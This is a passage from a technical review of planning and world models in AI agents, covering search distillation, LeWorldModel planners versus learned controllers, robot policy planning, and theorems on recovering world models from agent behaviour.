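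A search procedure may transfer to new problems better than its results do. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* points out that explicit minimax can find good moves in any problem with the same structure. A network trained on the chosen moves is not guaranteed to do so. Training on written searches gives a model the procedure as well as the answer, but the model may learn a version that works only with familiar positions and values.

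*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains language models on MCTS searches written as text, then tests them on 15 games from the Ludii collection that were not used in training. The prompt gives the rules, the current position, the player to move and the legal moves, so the model does not need to have memorized the game. It still has to work out which moves are legal in later positions.

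The study also compares training on five games with training on those games plus nine variants of each, 50 environments in total, under the same training budget. If the variants improved play on unfamiliar games, that would suggest that varied rules encourage a less specialized procedure, but it would not by itself show that the model had learned a general planner. The model might instead have learned habits that work in many board games, such as blocking an opponent who is about to complete a line. The study scores moves by the value an expert search assigns them and by how often they match that search's choice, and neither measure can distinguish such habits from planning.

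In contrast to work on search in text, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates programmed search algorithms on 19 held-out games and 360 others generated from rules on Wikipedia. One is Achi, an alignment game from Ghana played on a 3×3 board. A system turns each written description into a simulator, which the search algorithm uses to plan. The planner stays the same while the model changes greatly between games, because no two of the 360 simulators have the same states, actions or payoffs.

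Internal search has no comparable way to plug in a new simulator. The same transformer must interpret the new rules, predict positions and carry out the search, so poor play could come from any of these. MAV's format would make the causes easier to separate because it writes out each position. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which also uses chess as a testbed, represents a game only as a sequence of moves, so the model has to infer the position. With MAV's format, a simulator could correct every predicted board while the transformer continued to write the search. If play in an unfamiliar game then improved sharply, the world model would have been the main weakness; otherwise, the values or the search procedure would more likely be at fault.

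## One world model, with search and with a learned controller

Training MAV to write searches can also change its world model. In 2026, several teams avoided this by freezing a trained world model and changing only how the agent chooses actions.

### LeWorldModel and its planner

Most of these experiments use LeWorldModel, a small world model with about 15 million parameters that Maes and colleagues introduced in 2026. It learns separately for each task from recorded images and actions. An encoder turns an image into a latent state of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. One term in the training loss penalizes prediction error, and a second keeps the latent states well spread out. Without the second term, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state.

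LeWorldModel does not predict rewards. The agent gets a picture of the goal, and its planner looks for actions that minimize

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan and z_g is the latent state of the goal picture. Changing the goal only requires a new picture.

The planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM). A plan has five steps, and each step is a block of five actions. CEM samples 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, so choosing a plan takes 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predictor calls. By default, the agent carries out all 25 actions before it plans again.

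The standard tests are four simulated tasks. In Two-Room, an agent has to pass through a doorway. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to match a pose. In the usual setup, the goal is an image recorded 25 actions after the starting point, and the agent has 50 actions to reach it.

### A controller trained on recorded actions

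Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, replaced CEM with a network of 1.5 million parameters. Its inputs are the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of actions left, and its output is the next action. For each training example, the researchers took one frame from a recording and another frame h steps later, with h between 1 and 50. They treated the later frame as the goal and trained the network g to reproduce the action recorded at the earlier one:

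loss = ‖g(zₜ, zₜ₊ₕ, h) − aₜ‖²

The recorded action is a reasonable target because it and the actions that followed led to the later frame. A network that infers an action from its result is called an inverse dynamics model. Training this one took about 20 minutes per task on one processor.

| Task | Success with CEM | Success with the controller | Speedup per decision | Speedup per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
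| Two-Room | 84.0% | 100.0% | 104× | 38× |
| Push-T | 82.5% | 84.2% | 106× | 33× |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.0% | 98.7% | 130× | 2.2× |
| Reacher | 70.3% | 99.7% | 110× | 7.8× |

These success rates come from tests with 200 episodes each. In smaller tests with 50 episodes, CEM was ahead on Push-T, 89.3% to 84.7%, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The controller made each decision 100 to 130 times faster than CEM, but complete episodes sped up less because the simulation also takes time. An episode of OGBench-Cube took 9.2 seconds with the controller and 20.1 seconds with CEM.

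The controller reuses the world model's encoder and learns its actions by imitating the recordings. It never calls the predictor, in training or in use. None of its training data came from CEM, so it is not a distilled version of CEM. The results therefore show that imitation works better than CEM on most of these tasks, given this encoder and these recordings, not that a network can learn CEM's planning. CEM had to find its actions without any examples of good ones.

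Nguyen and colleagues credit the smooth geometry of the latent space, which they argue already contains much of what a planner would find. They did not compare encoders trained with and without the term that spreads out the latent states, so this explanation remains untested. The geometry was also not enough in an earlier attempt, in which the researchers drew a straight line through the latent space from start to goal and had a network supply the actions. The network inferred the action between two consecutive latent states almost perfectly (R² = 0.993, where 1 is exact), but this method succeeded in only 34% of Two-Room episodes because the route has to bend through the doorway.

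The final controller learned such routes from training examples with distant goals. When the researchers trained it only on the next frame, its success rate fell to 34% on Two-Room and 35% on Push-T. The final controller's individual actions can be inaccurate, with an R² of 0.20 on Two-Room. It still succeeds every time there because it observes the scene again after every action and only needs to move in roughly the right direction.

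The comparison with CEM is also harder to interpret because the controller chooses an action from a new image 50 times in a full episode, while CEM plans only twice. Nguyen and colleagues tested CEM with 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan, and its success never exceeded 86% on Two-Room, 68% on OGBench-Cube or 76% on Reacher. That rules out a shortage of rollouts as the main problem, but they did not vary how often CEM replanned.

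### Replanning after one block or after five

One would expect CEM to do better if it replanned more often. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on Push-T when they compared it with LePlanner, their learned controller:

| Planner on Push-T | Replans after one block | Replans after five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner | 94% | 88% |

Both planners attempted the same 50 pairs of starts and goals. The learned controller led by 60 percentage points with one setting and trailed by 2, or one episode, with the other. Conclusions about search could therefore differ greatly depending on which setting a comparison reported.

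CEM's performance probably drops because it scores plans only by where they end. If the goal is one block away, a plan that arrives in the first block and stays there scores the same as one that arrives in the fifth. An agent that picks the slower plan, executes its first block and replans has five new blocks and can delay again. If each executed block covers a fifth of the remaining distance, 11% of the original distance (0.8¹⁰) is left when the episode ends after ten blocks. Bansal and colleagues call this horizon-reset procrastination.

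They demonstrated it in an early version of LePlanner, which trained with the same kind of cost. Its success rate was 88% when it executed whole plans and 52% when it replanned after every block. More time did not help, with success at 50%, 48% and 50% for limits of 50, 100 and 200 actions. The latent distance to the goal, D, roughly followed

Dₙ₊₁ = cDₙ + b

from one replan to the next, so it settled at b / (1 − c). With the measured values c = 0.579 and b = 0.041, that is 0.097, apparently too far from the goal to count as success.

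Bansal and colleagues then changed the training loss to measure the distance at the time the goal occurred in the recording. They also added a smaller term for staying at the goal, which made no clear difference to success. The settling distance fell to 0.039, and success with frequent replanning rose from 52% to 94%. They did not correct CEM's cost function, so its 34% success rate may reflect that function more than any weakness of search.

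LePlanner's 98% success rate on Push-T, given in the paper's summary, comes from the best of eleven sets of test episodes, and the average was 94.5%. On OGBench-Cube, LePlanner succeeded in 92% of episodes with less frequent replanning and 82% with more frequent replanning. It solved every episode of Two-Room and Reacher at both frequencies.

LePlanner comes closer to amortizing a planner than the inverse dynamics controller does. It revises each plan three times, using the frozen predictor to predict the result. During training, gradients pass through the predictor, so LePlanner learns which changes to a plan would bring the predicted result closer to the goal. Training uses recorded actions only to penalize implausible plans, not as targets to reproduce.

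LePlanner's revision procedure works only near the depth it was trained for, so extra computing time helps little. When Bansal and colleagues let the trained controller keep revising, the predicted cost fell up to the fifth revision and rose from the sixth.

### Generating plans and checking them with the predictor

Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *LeFlow*, kept more of the search. Their planner makes each decision in three steps:

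1. A generative network proposes 64 paths of latent states from the current state to the goal.
2. An inverse dynamics network converts each path into actions.
3. The frozen predictor simulates the actions, and the agent executes the sequence that ends closest to the goal.

With five predictions per path, this takes 320 predictor calls. LeFlow succeeded in 100% of episodes on Two-Room and OGBench-Cube, 95.2% on Push-T and 86.8% on Reacher. Complete evaluations ran 4.5 to 14.4 times faster than with CEM.

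The third step is there because the generative network can propose paths that no actions could follow. Huang and colleagues call this check essential, and tested it with 200 episodes per task:

| Version | Push-T | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| 64 random paths, best one chosen by rollout | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| one random path, unchecked | 94.0% | 77.0% |
| one path from a deterministic network, unchecked | 95.5% | 83.0% |

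On the other two tasks, success exceeded 99.5% with or without the check, so the evidence that it is "essential" comes mainly from Reacher. On Reacher, the advantage shrinks from 10.5 points to 4.5 when compared with a deterministic network, which always proposes the same path for a given start and goal. Part of the check's benefit therefore comes from rejecting bad proposals that random sampling introduced. Nguyen and colleagues' controller reached 99.7% on Reacher without any rollouts, which suggests that the need for the check comes more from LeFlow's design than from the task.

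Imitation may explain much of the success of both methods, because LeFlow also learns its paths and actions from recordings. Huang and colleagues' baselines include an ordinary policy trained to imitate recorded actions toward a given goal. It scored 100% on Two-Room, 84% on OGBench-Cube and 75% on Push-T, beating CEM with LeWorldModel on the first two.

Huang and colleagues also tried LeFlow with a different frozen world model, DINO-WM, on Push-T. With 512 proposals, LeFlow succeeded in 86% of 50 cases and finished in two and a half minutes, while CEM succeeded in 84% and took 37 minutes. But they had to retrain LeFlow's path generator and inverse dynamics network for the new latent states, whereas CEM can run with either world model without any training.

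### Adding planning to a trained robot policy

Other teams did the reverse, adding a world model and a planner to a policy that acts without lookahead. Two of them used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of robot movements.

In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter world model on a large collection of robot recordings, and then on 50 attempts by π0.5 at each of five real tasks, such as stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. To plan, the robot samples several action sequences from the policy, predicts the outcome of each and executes the one with the best estimated value. This raised its success rate by 14%.

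Jain and colleagues also used WEAVER to fine-tune the policy. They simulated longer sequences of actions, chose the best one from each starting point, and trained the policy to reproduce it if it was better than the policy's expected result. This raised the success rate by 38% without further practice on the real robot.

The same world model therefore helped more in training than at decision time. A planner that chooses among the policy's proposals cannot help when they are all bad, while fine-tuning improves the proposals. However, fine-tuning used longer simulations than the planner did, so the difference is not due only to when the model was used.

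Planning also delays the robot, whereas the fine-tuned policy can act without waiting for predictions. In a test of video quality, WEAVER took 4.8 seconds to generate its predictions, compared with 14.7 seconds for an earlier robot world model, Ctrl-World. Jain and colleagues trained WEAVER further to generate predictions in fewer steps, which made planning 5 to 10 times faster than with earlier models.

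Fine-tuning requires access to the policy's weights, which companies often keep private. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, assume that they can only ask the policy for actions. Their system leaves the policy in control until it seems to be stuck. To detect this, they trained a value function on 200 labeled attempts per task:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here s′ is the next state, and l is −1 at success and 1 everywhere else. If a run succeeds k steps later, V equals 1 − 2γᵏ⁺¹. With γ = 0.99, for example, V falls from 0.28 at 100 steps before success to −0.62 at 20 steps before. If the run never succeeds, V stays at 1.

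When V remains too high, CEM uses a small world model to search for a correction, starting from the policy's proposed actions. The search minimizes V, so it favors states from which the policy usually succeeds. After a few actions, the policy takes over again. The planner needs only a short horizon because the policy can already finish the task from a good position.

On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks, π0.5 normally succeeds 98.0% of the time. When Crosby and colleagues varied the starting positions of the arm and the objects, its success rate fell to 72.6%, and planning raised it to 81.5%. On a real arm with a different policy, planning raised the success rate from 40% to 60%. Each planning cycle took 108 milliseconds, while two related systems that generate video took 2 and 20 seconds per intervention. The training attempts had the same kinds of variation as the tests,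 so these experiments didn't test how the system handles new kinds.

### Choosing among imagined futures

A world action model generates a sequence of actions together with a picture of the expected result. One easy way to plan with it is to generate several such pairs and execute the actions with the most promising picture. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured how much this could achieve with the world action model Cosmos Policy in simulated kitchens.

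They took 48 decision points from recorded episodes and generated 16 candidate action sequences for each. For each candidate, they reset the simulator to the state at that decision point, executed the actions and let the policy continue to the end of the episode. Choosing a candidate at random would succeed 68.9% of the time, and choosing a successful one whenever there was one would succeed 79.2% of the time.

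This potential gain came from very few decisions. At 42 of the 48 points, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. At the other six, an average of 17.7% succeeded. The maximum gain over random choice is therefore

(6 / 48) × (1 − 0.177) = 10.3 percentage points

At the six decisions that mattered, none of the scores that a robot could use clearly beat random choice. A learned value estimate and a vision-language model's judgment of progress each picked a failing candidate every time. Similarity to the current image picked one successful candidate, about as many as chance would. Six decisions are too few to rank the scores, but a second experiment with 64 decision points had a similar result. Random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time, choosing by learned value 51.6% and perfect choice 59.4%.

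In full episodes across 24 tasks, choosing among four candidates by learned value gave a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate, a difference of 0.9 points with an uncertainty range of −1.5 to +3.2. Selecting candidates whose actions differed more did not help either, because it did not increase the number of decision points with a successful candidate. Yuan and colleagues could not tell whether the predicted images fail to show the important differences or the scores fail to reflect them.

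Crosby and colleagues trained their value function on the policy's own successes and failures, whereas Yuan and colleagues did not fit any of their scores to task outcomes. This may be one reason planning helped more in *Back on Track*. That system also intervenes mainly when the policy is at risk of failing, and a different choice is more likely to change the outcome then.

A policy might not need future images if they add so little to its decisions. Yuan and colleagues list Fast-WAM among several recent projects that examine whether a policy can benefit from predictive information without generating such images at every control step. Such a policy would resemble Nguyen and colleagues' controller, which uses a representation shaped by learning to predict but makes no predictions when it acts.

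### Horizons, irreversible actions and new goals

The learned controllers do worse on Push-T when the goal is farther away or the plan is longer. Nguyen and colleagues' controller succeeded 94.0% of the time when the goal was 5 actions away and 70.0% when it was 50 away, the longest distance in that test. Huang and colleagues trained versions of LeFlow with longer plans, and success fell from 94% with 25 actions to 32% with 50 and 6% with 100. They attribute the drop to both their method and the benchmark, which was designed for short tasks. Neither result has a matching success rate for CEM, so it is unknown whether success would fall less with search in the same world model.

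Irreversible actions are a more serious gap. In the LeWorldModel tasks, unlike in Sokoban, an agent can usually correct a mistake, which favors a controller that takes a new observation after every action. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their controller does not consider consequences several steps ahead. For tasks with irreversible mistakes, they suggest using the controller to propose actions and occasionally using CEM to correct them, but have not tested this combination.

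The robot experiments do not establish whether planning prevents mistakes that are hard to undo. Spilled coffee beans are hard to put back, but WEAVER's overall gain does not show whether planning prevented spills. The system in *Back on Track* acts only after the policy has lost progress, which may be too late if the damage is permanent.

In the main LeWorldModel tests, the goals were images from the same kind of recordings the controllers had trained on. Results changed little on episodes held out from training, where Nguyen and colleagues' controller had 84.8% success on Push-T and LeFlow had 97.2%. None of the three teams tested a different kind of goal, such as reaching a target while staying out of part of a room. CEM could handle such a goal with an extra term in its objective, if someone could express the forbidden area in terms of latent states. The inverse dynamics controller has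 no input for such a condition, and LePlanner would need retraining. LeFlow could apply the condition when it checks its proposals, but it would find a suitable path only if its generator had proposed one.

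## Recovering a world model from a policy

Nguyen and colleagues' controller never calls a world model when it acts, but its choices depend on what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can calculate the probabilities that govern its environment by querying the agent's choices, without seeing its weights. The result challenges Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that agents can do without models because the world is its own best model.

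### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, written p below. The agent always observes the current state and can reach any state from any other. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error. It does not include rewards.

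A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which might be to reach a room eventually or to be in it at the next step. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer, in which case its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest alternative.

The agent is a deterministic policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. It must satisfy a regret bound, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about the agent's design or training.

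For any such agent with n > 1, the policy determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimates therefore improve as the agent gets better or can handle deeper goals.

### Finding a probability from a change of choice

The delivery robot's building doesn't meet the assumptions, because the robot can never leave G or H. Suppose the building now has corridors back from G and H, and the door from A to G sticks. Each time the robot pushes the door, it gets through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays in A.

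To recover the 0.3, an observer offers the robot a choice of two goals. In both, the robot has to push the door ten times, returning to A whenever it gets through. It achieves one goal if the door opens at most k times and the other if the door opens more than k times. The goals require different first actions, so the robot's first action reveals which one it is pursuing. The observer repeats the question for each k:

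| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | more than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | more than k |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | more than k |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | at most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | at most k |

An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce the same switch. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each k and never has to watch it push the door.

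A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong point. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely goal only if that goal is at least half as likely as the other, so here it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts narrow this range. Ten attempts require a depth of 21 (one subgoal for the first action and two for each attempt), and the theorem then limits an optimal robot's error to 0.145. With 100 attempts, the limit falls to 0.046. The limit is the same for a robot with δ = 0.9 and 1,000 attempts, so even an agent that usually fails can reveal an accurate model if the bound holds for very deep goals.

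Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the error limit for an optimal robot with 100 attempts would be 0.003, three times the probability, and the observer would estimate zero. An agent can meet the regret bound without learning about such events.

### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that a world model cannot be recovered from the policy of a myopic agent, which cares only about the state immediately after its next action. It only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to a desired state. If one door opens 60% of the time and another 50%, it picks the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 6% and 5%. Its choices can show that one action is at least as likely to succeed as another, but they put no limit on either probability.

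In the sticky-door example, the robot has to compare different numbers of successes with the same action, and the comparison depends on how likely that action is to succeed. The theorem therefore depends on the kind of goals an agent can handle as well as how often it achieves them.

An agent that pursues only one goal also reveals little about its environment, even if the goal is long-term. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if all environments are equally likely beforehand. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. So most of the information the theorem recovers must come from the agent's responses to different goals.

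### Experiments with agents that break the rules

Few real agents meet a regret bound for every goal. To test whether this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, and the researchers trained ten agents for each amount.

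The experiments used simpler questions about unbroken runs. For the sticky door, the observer might ask the robot to choose between ten failures in a row, which have a probability of 2.8%, and k successes in a row. Two successes have a probability of 9% and three have 2.7%, so the robot chooses the successes when k is two and the failures when k is three. The observer can take the midpoint, 2.5 successes, and solve for the success probability that makes the two runs equally likely, which is about 0.28.

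All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate with training and with deeper goals. The table gives the mean error.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

How good these figures are depends on which outcomes the average includes. If it includes all 20 states, the true probabilities average 0.05, so estimating zero for every outcome would give a mean error of 0.05, lower than many of the figures in the table. If it includes only outcomes that can occur, estimating zero would give a mean error of at least 0.2, and the recovered models look much better. Richens and colleagues say only that they averaged over all combinations of state, action and outcome.

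A bigger limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one learned a world model from its experience and used it to calculate which goal was more likely to succeed. The procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiments show that it can recover a model from behavior, even when the agent is unreliable. They do not test whether an agent trained without a world model would develop one. Goals deeper than 50 helped so little because they could bring the estimates closer to an agent's own model but could not correct that model's errors.

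### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent that observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. The environment must still be finite, with fixed probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other.

If the agent can choose at random, δ has to be below 0.5. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals succeeds half the time. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0.5 could pass every test by tossing coins, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below 0.5, the agent has to favor the better goal when their chances differ a lot, and the observer can find where it switches by noting which action is more likely.

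The result for hidden states applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the sticky door ten times, even if it never knows where it is, and each push still has a 0.3 chance of getting it through. The robot makes only one informed decision, at the start, when it picks the more likely goal.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent may achieve a goal without realizing it, because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent cannot see. If they referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because wandering would no longer be optimal. The extension therefore shows how little navigation the proof requires, and is weaker evidence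 about what an agent must learn to find its way through a partly hidden world.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent must handle. The goals in the original proof combine every order in which successes and failures could occur, which is 1,024 sequences for ten attempts. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, using unbroken runs like those in the experiments. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. For suboptimal agents, this part of the proof assumes a deterministic policy and δ below 0.5.

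### Agents that know the world in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it breaks the regret bound. Small losses can compound, so an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each of 500 successive subgoals would have less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing them all.

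This is consistent with the theorem, which applies up to a chosen depth. But it undermines Richens and colleagues' conclusion that an observer can make the model as accurate as desired by using deep enough goals, even if the agent often fails. For the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, the same δ cannot hold as the goals get deeper.

Part of the answer was already in the original paper. The proof needs the regret bound only for a small set of goals concerning the transition in question, and the experiments recovered useful estimates from agents that broke the bound. Lu and colleagues develop the first point by certifying one transition at a time. For each certified transition, the error is at most

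1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

Only the first term shrinks as goals get deeper. For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, the second term stays at 0.026 at any depth. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, to check the agent's choices against it. It can therefore test what an agent has learned about a known environment, but it cannot recover the dynamics of an unknown one.

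Outside the certified transitions, Lu and colleagues prove that a model built to fit the agent's behavior must differ from the real environment.

Even for a competent agent, the theorem covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier result of theirs and conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Transition probabilities may show that two things change together without showing which one causes the other.

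### From recoverable to represented

The theorem appears in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and the later version changes "need" to "contain." Both words suggest more than the proof establishes. Richens and colleagues state that the proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

An observer can recover the probabilities from an agent that never predicts anything. The experiments' environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Suppose an engineer who knows all the probabilities works out the best first action for each combination at 100 values of k and stores the results in a lookup table, which takes 200,000 entries. Another 400 entries give the actions that move the agent toward each of the 20 states from wherever it is. An agent using this table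 is optimal at all the goals that the proof uses, so its choices are enough to recover the probabilities. But it only looks up actions that the engineer planned in advance, and no entry in the table contains a probability.

Richens and colleagues could reply that the table and the probabilities carry the same information, within the error bound, and that this is all they mean by a world model. On that definition, the table contains one. Zhu likewise notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The definition is consistent, but it does not distinguish an agent that stores finished plans from one that can make new plans.

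The number of possible goals gives some reason to expect that, in practice, an agent has more than a table of answers. That number grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out, so no agent could store a separate answer to every goal. A network that handled most of them would probably have to reuse the same knowledge across goals, and predictions of what each action does would be efficient to reuse. This argument is plausible, but it is about how networks learn, and the theorem does not depend on it or prove it.

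Three claims about an agent's knowledge therefore need different evidence:

| Knowledge is | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| recoverable | an observer can calculate it from the agent's choices or values | the lookup table |
| represented | researchers can find it inside the network, and changing it changes behavior in the expected way | the routes in the Sokoban agent's memory |
| removable | another planner can use the component that holds it | LeWorldModel's predictor |

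An agent can also represent knowledge that cannot be recovered from its behavior. If it has a good model but plans badly, its choices may be too poor to reveal what it has learned. Richens and colleagues accept that probes could recover the model in such cases when their own method fails, but they caution that a probe may itself compute some of the information it appears to find in the agent.

Richens and colleagues are more skeptical of interventions. They argue that researchers who expect an agent to behave sensibly after they edit its internal representation may be assuming the causal model they want to find. This is a fair warning about interpreting a successful edit, but the experiment is still a real test because an edit can also fail to change the behavior, as most of the edits based on the Sokoban probes did.

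In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO in the game Crafter, then changed one feature of a state and nothing else, and recorded how the agent's value estimate changed. They conclude that the value function forms a world model after enough training. These tests show what the value function has learned to respond to, but a sensible change in value is not enough to show that the network predicts the next state. The network could have learned that a nearby enemy lowers the expected reward without predicting where the enemy will move.

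*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) raises the separate question of where an agent's knowledge is stored. In the theorem, the agent receives its goal as an explicit input, and the observer extracts the model by varying that goal. When an agent must infer its situation from its own experience, the observer has no such input to vary, so whatever the agent knows about its situation must be in its memory.

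### Giving the recovered model to another learner

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, come closest to testing whether a new planner can use an agent's hidden knowledge. They use the agent's value estimates instead of its choices. Suppose that, for some goal, the robot assigns a value of 10 to being in G next, 4 to being in A next, and 5.8 to pushing the sticky door. The probability of getting through must then be (5.8 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.3. If G and A had the same value, any probability would fit, and the observer would need a goal that gives them different values.

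With many possible next states, the observer needs more such equations. Letcher and colleagues prove that one typical goal is enough in a finite deterministic environment, while a stochastic one can require as many goals as there are states. Their method, P-learning, adjusts a candidate model until it is consistent with the agent's values, policies and rewards. Standard Q-learning instead adjusts the values to fit a fixed environment.

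These agents were model-free, unlike those in Richens and colleagues' experiments. In a grid of four rooms, recovering the dynamics almost perfectly took one goal when there was no randomness, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, which has continuous states, four goals were enough to recover an accurate model. The better an agent performed, the more accurate its recovered model tended to be (rank correlation of 0.98).

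Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the model recovered from the Reacher agent. The original agent had learned only to reach positions, but the new policies were nearly optimal at goals such as reaching a particular angular velocity. The agent's values therefore contained enough information to train policies for a kind of goal the agent had never trained on.

This is good evidence that model-free training can store reusable knowledge of an environment, at least in small simulated tasks. But P-learning had to build the model as a separate network, using the agent's values and the known reward functions, rather than extract a working component from the agent. The policies for the new goals then came from a further round of training, so the experiment does not show that the original agent had a planner that could have used its knowledge to pursue those goals.

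## Whether the planner and the world model can still be told apart

Letcher and colleagues had to build a world model from an agent's values because the agent had no separate world model to extract. In many other agents, researchers could replace one component and see how the rest performed. The table compares the main cases.

| System | Where lookahead happens | What is learned | What researchers replaced | What followed |
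|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | tree search before each move | world model, policy prior, values | tree search, with breadth-first search | performance collapsed |
| MuZero | tree search before each move | world model, policy prior, values | learned model, with an exact simulator | little change on most tasks |
| TD-MPC2 | MPC before each action | world model, policy, values | planner, with the policy alone | much worse on hard tasks |
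| BMPC | MPC before each action | world model, policy, values | planner, with the policy alone | almost no loss |
| Byravan and colleagues' OP3 robot | MPC before each action | world model, proposals | trained proposals, with random ones | planning became almost useless |
| Dreamer | imagined practice in training | world model, policy, values | PlaNet's search, with a policy and values | far less computation per decision, no isolated test of quality |
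| AlphaGo Zero | tree search before each move | policy, values | search, with the network alone | 2,130 rating points lost |
| ChessBench transformer | Stockfish's search, when it labeled the data | move values | Stockfish, with the transformer | 412 rating points below Stockfish |
| Leela's policy network | inside the network | one set of weights | no part, only activations | winning moves became less likely |
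| DRC, the Sokoban agent | inside the network, over several steps | one set of weights | no part, only memory contents | the agent often took another route |
| MAV | a program or written text | rules, values and moves in one transformer | programmed search, with written search after more training | larger searches helped both versions |
| LeWorldModel | CEM before each plan | world model | CEM, with learned controllers | similar or better success on most short tasks |
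| Model-free Reacher agent | none | policy, values | its policy, with new ones trained in a recovered model | nearly optimal at a new kind of goal |

LeWorldModel comes closest to passing the test of replacing the planner. CEM, LePlanner and LeFlow all use the same frozen predictor. The inverse dynamics controller does not count because it never calls the predictor. MuZero fails the test when breadth-first search replaces its planner, because breadth-first search cannot cope with errors in MuZero's value function. In LeWorldModel, CEM does not use a value function.

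When researchers replaced the model and kept the planner, they nearly always kept the task the same. MuZero's search worked with a simulator of the same game, and CEM worked with a second world model of the same block-pushing task. In the earlier experiments, only the programmed search algorithms moved between very different models, playing hundreds of games from generated simulators. No trained agent has done anything comparable while keeping its own prior and values.

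There is even less evidence from changing the goal. Byravan and colleagues' agents handled thousands of target poses and LeWorldModel accepts any goal picture, but these systems were built for those kinds of goals. The Reacher agent could use its knowledge for a different kind of goal only after more training. In Leela's policy network and DRC, the same weights store how pieces or boxes move and perform the lookahead, so nobody can replace the planner or the model separately.

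### A search that accepts many goals

Most of the agents in these results learned only one task. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that systems trained on more varied problems may develop a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan for achieving it.

His argument starts from how efficient planning works. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store when time is scarce first finds a free hour and then chooses the store closest to where they will be. They don't imagine many complete trips and discard the bad ones. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle can plan the stretch to San Francisco as a smaller problem of the same type. A search that breaks problems down this way has to be able to plan for the goal of each subproblem, so it can already work with many goals.

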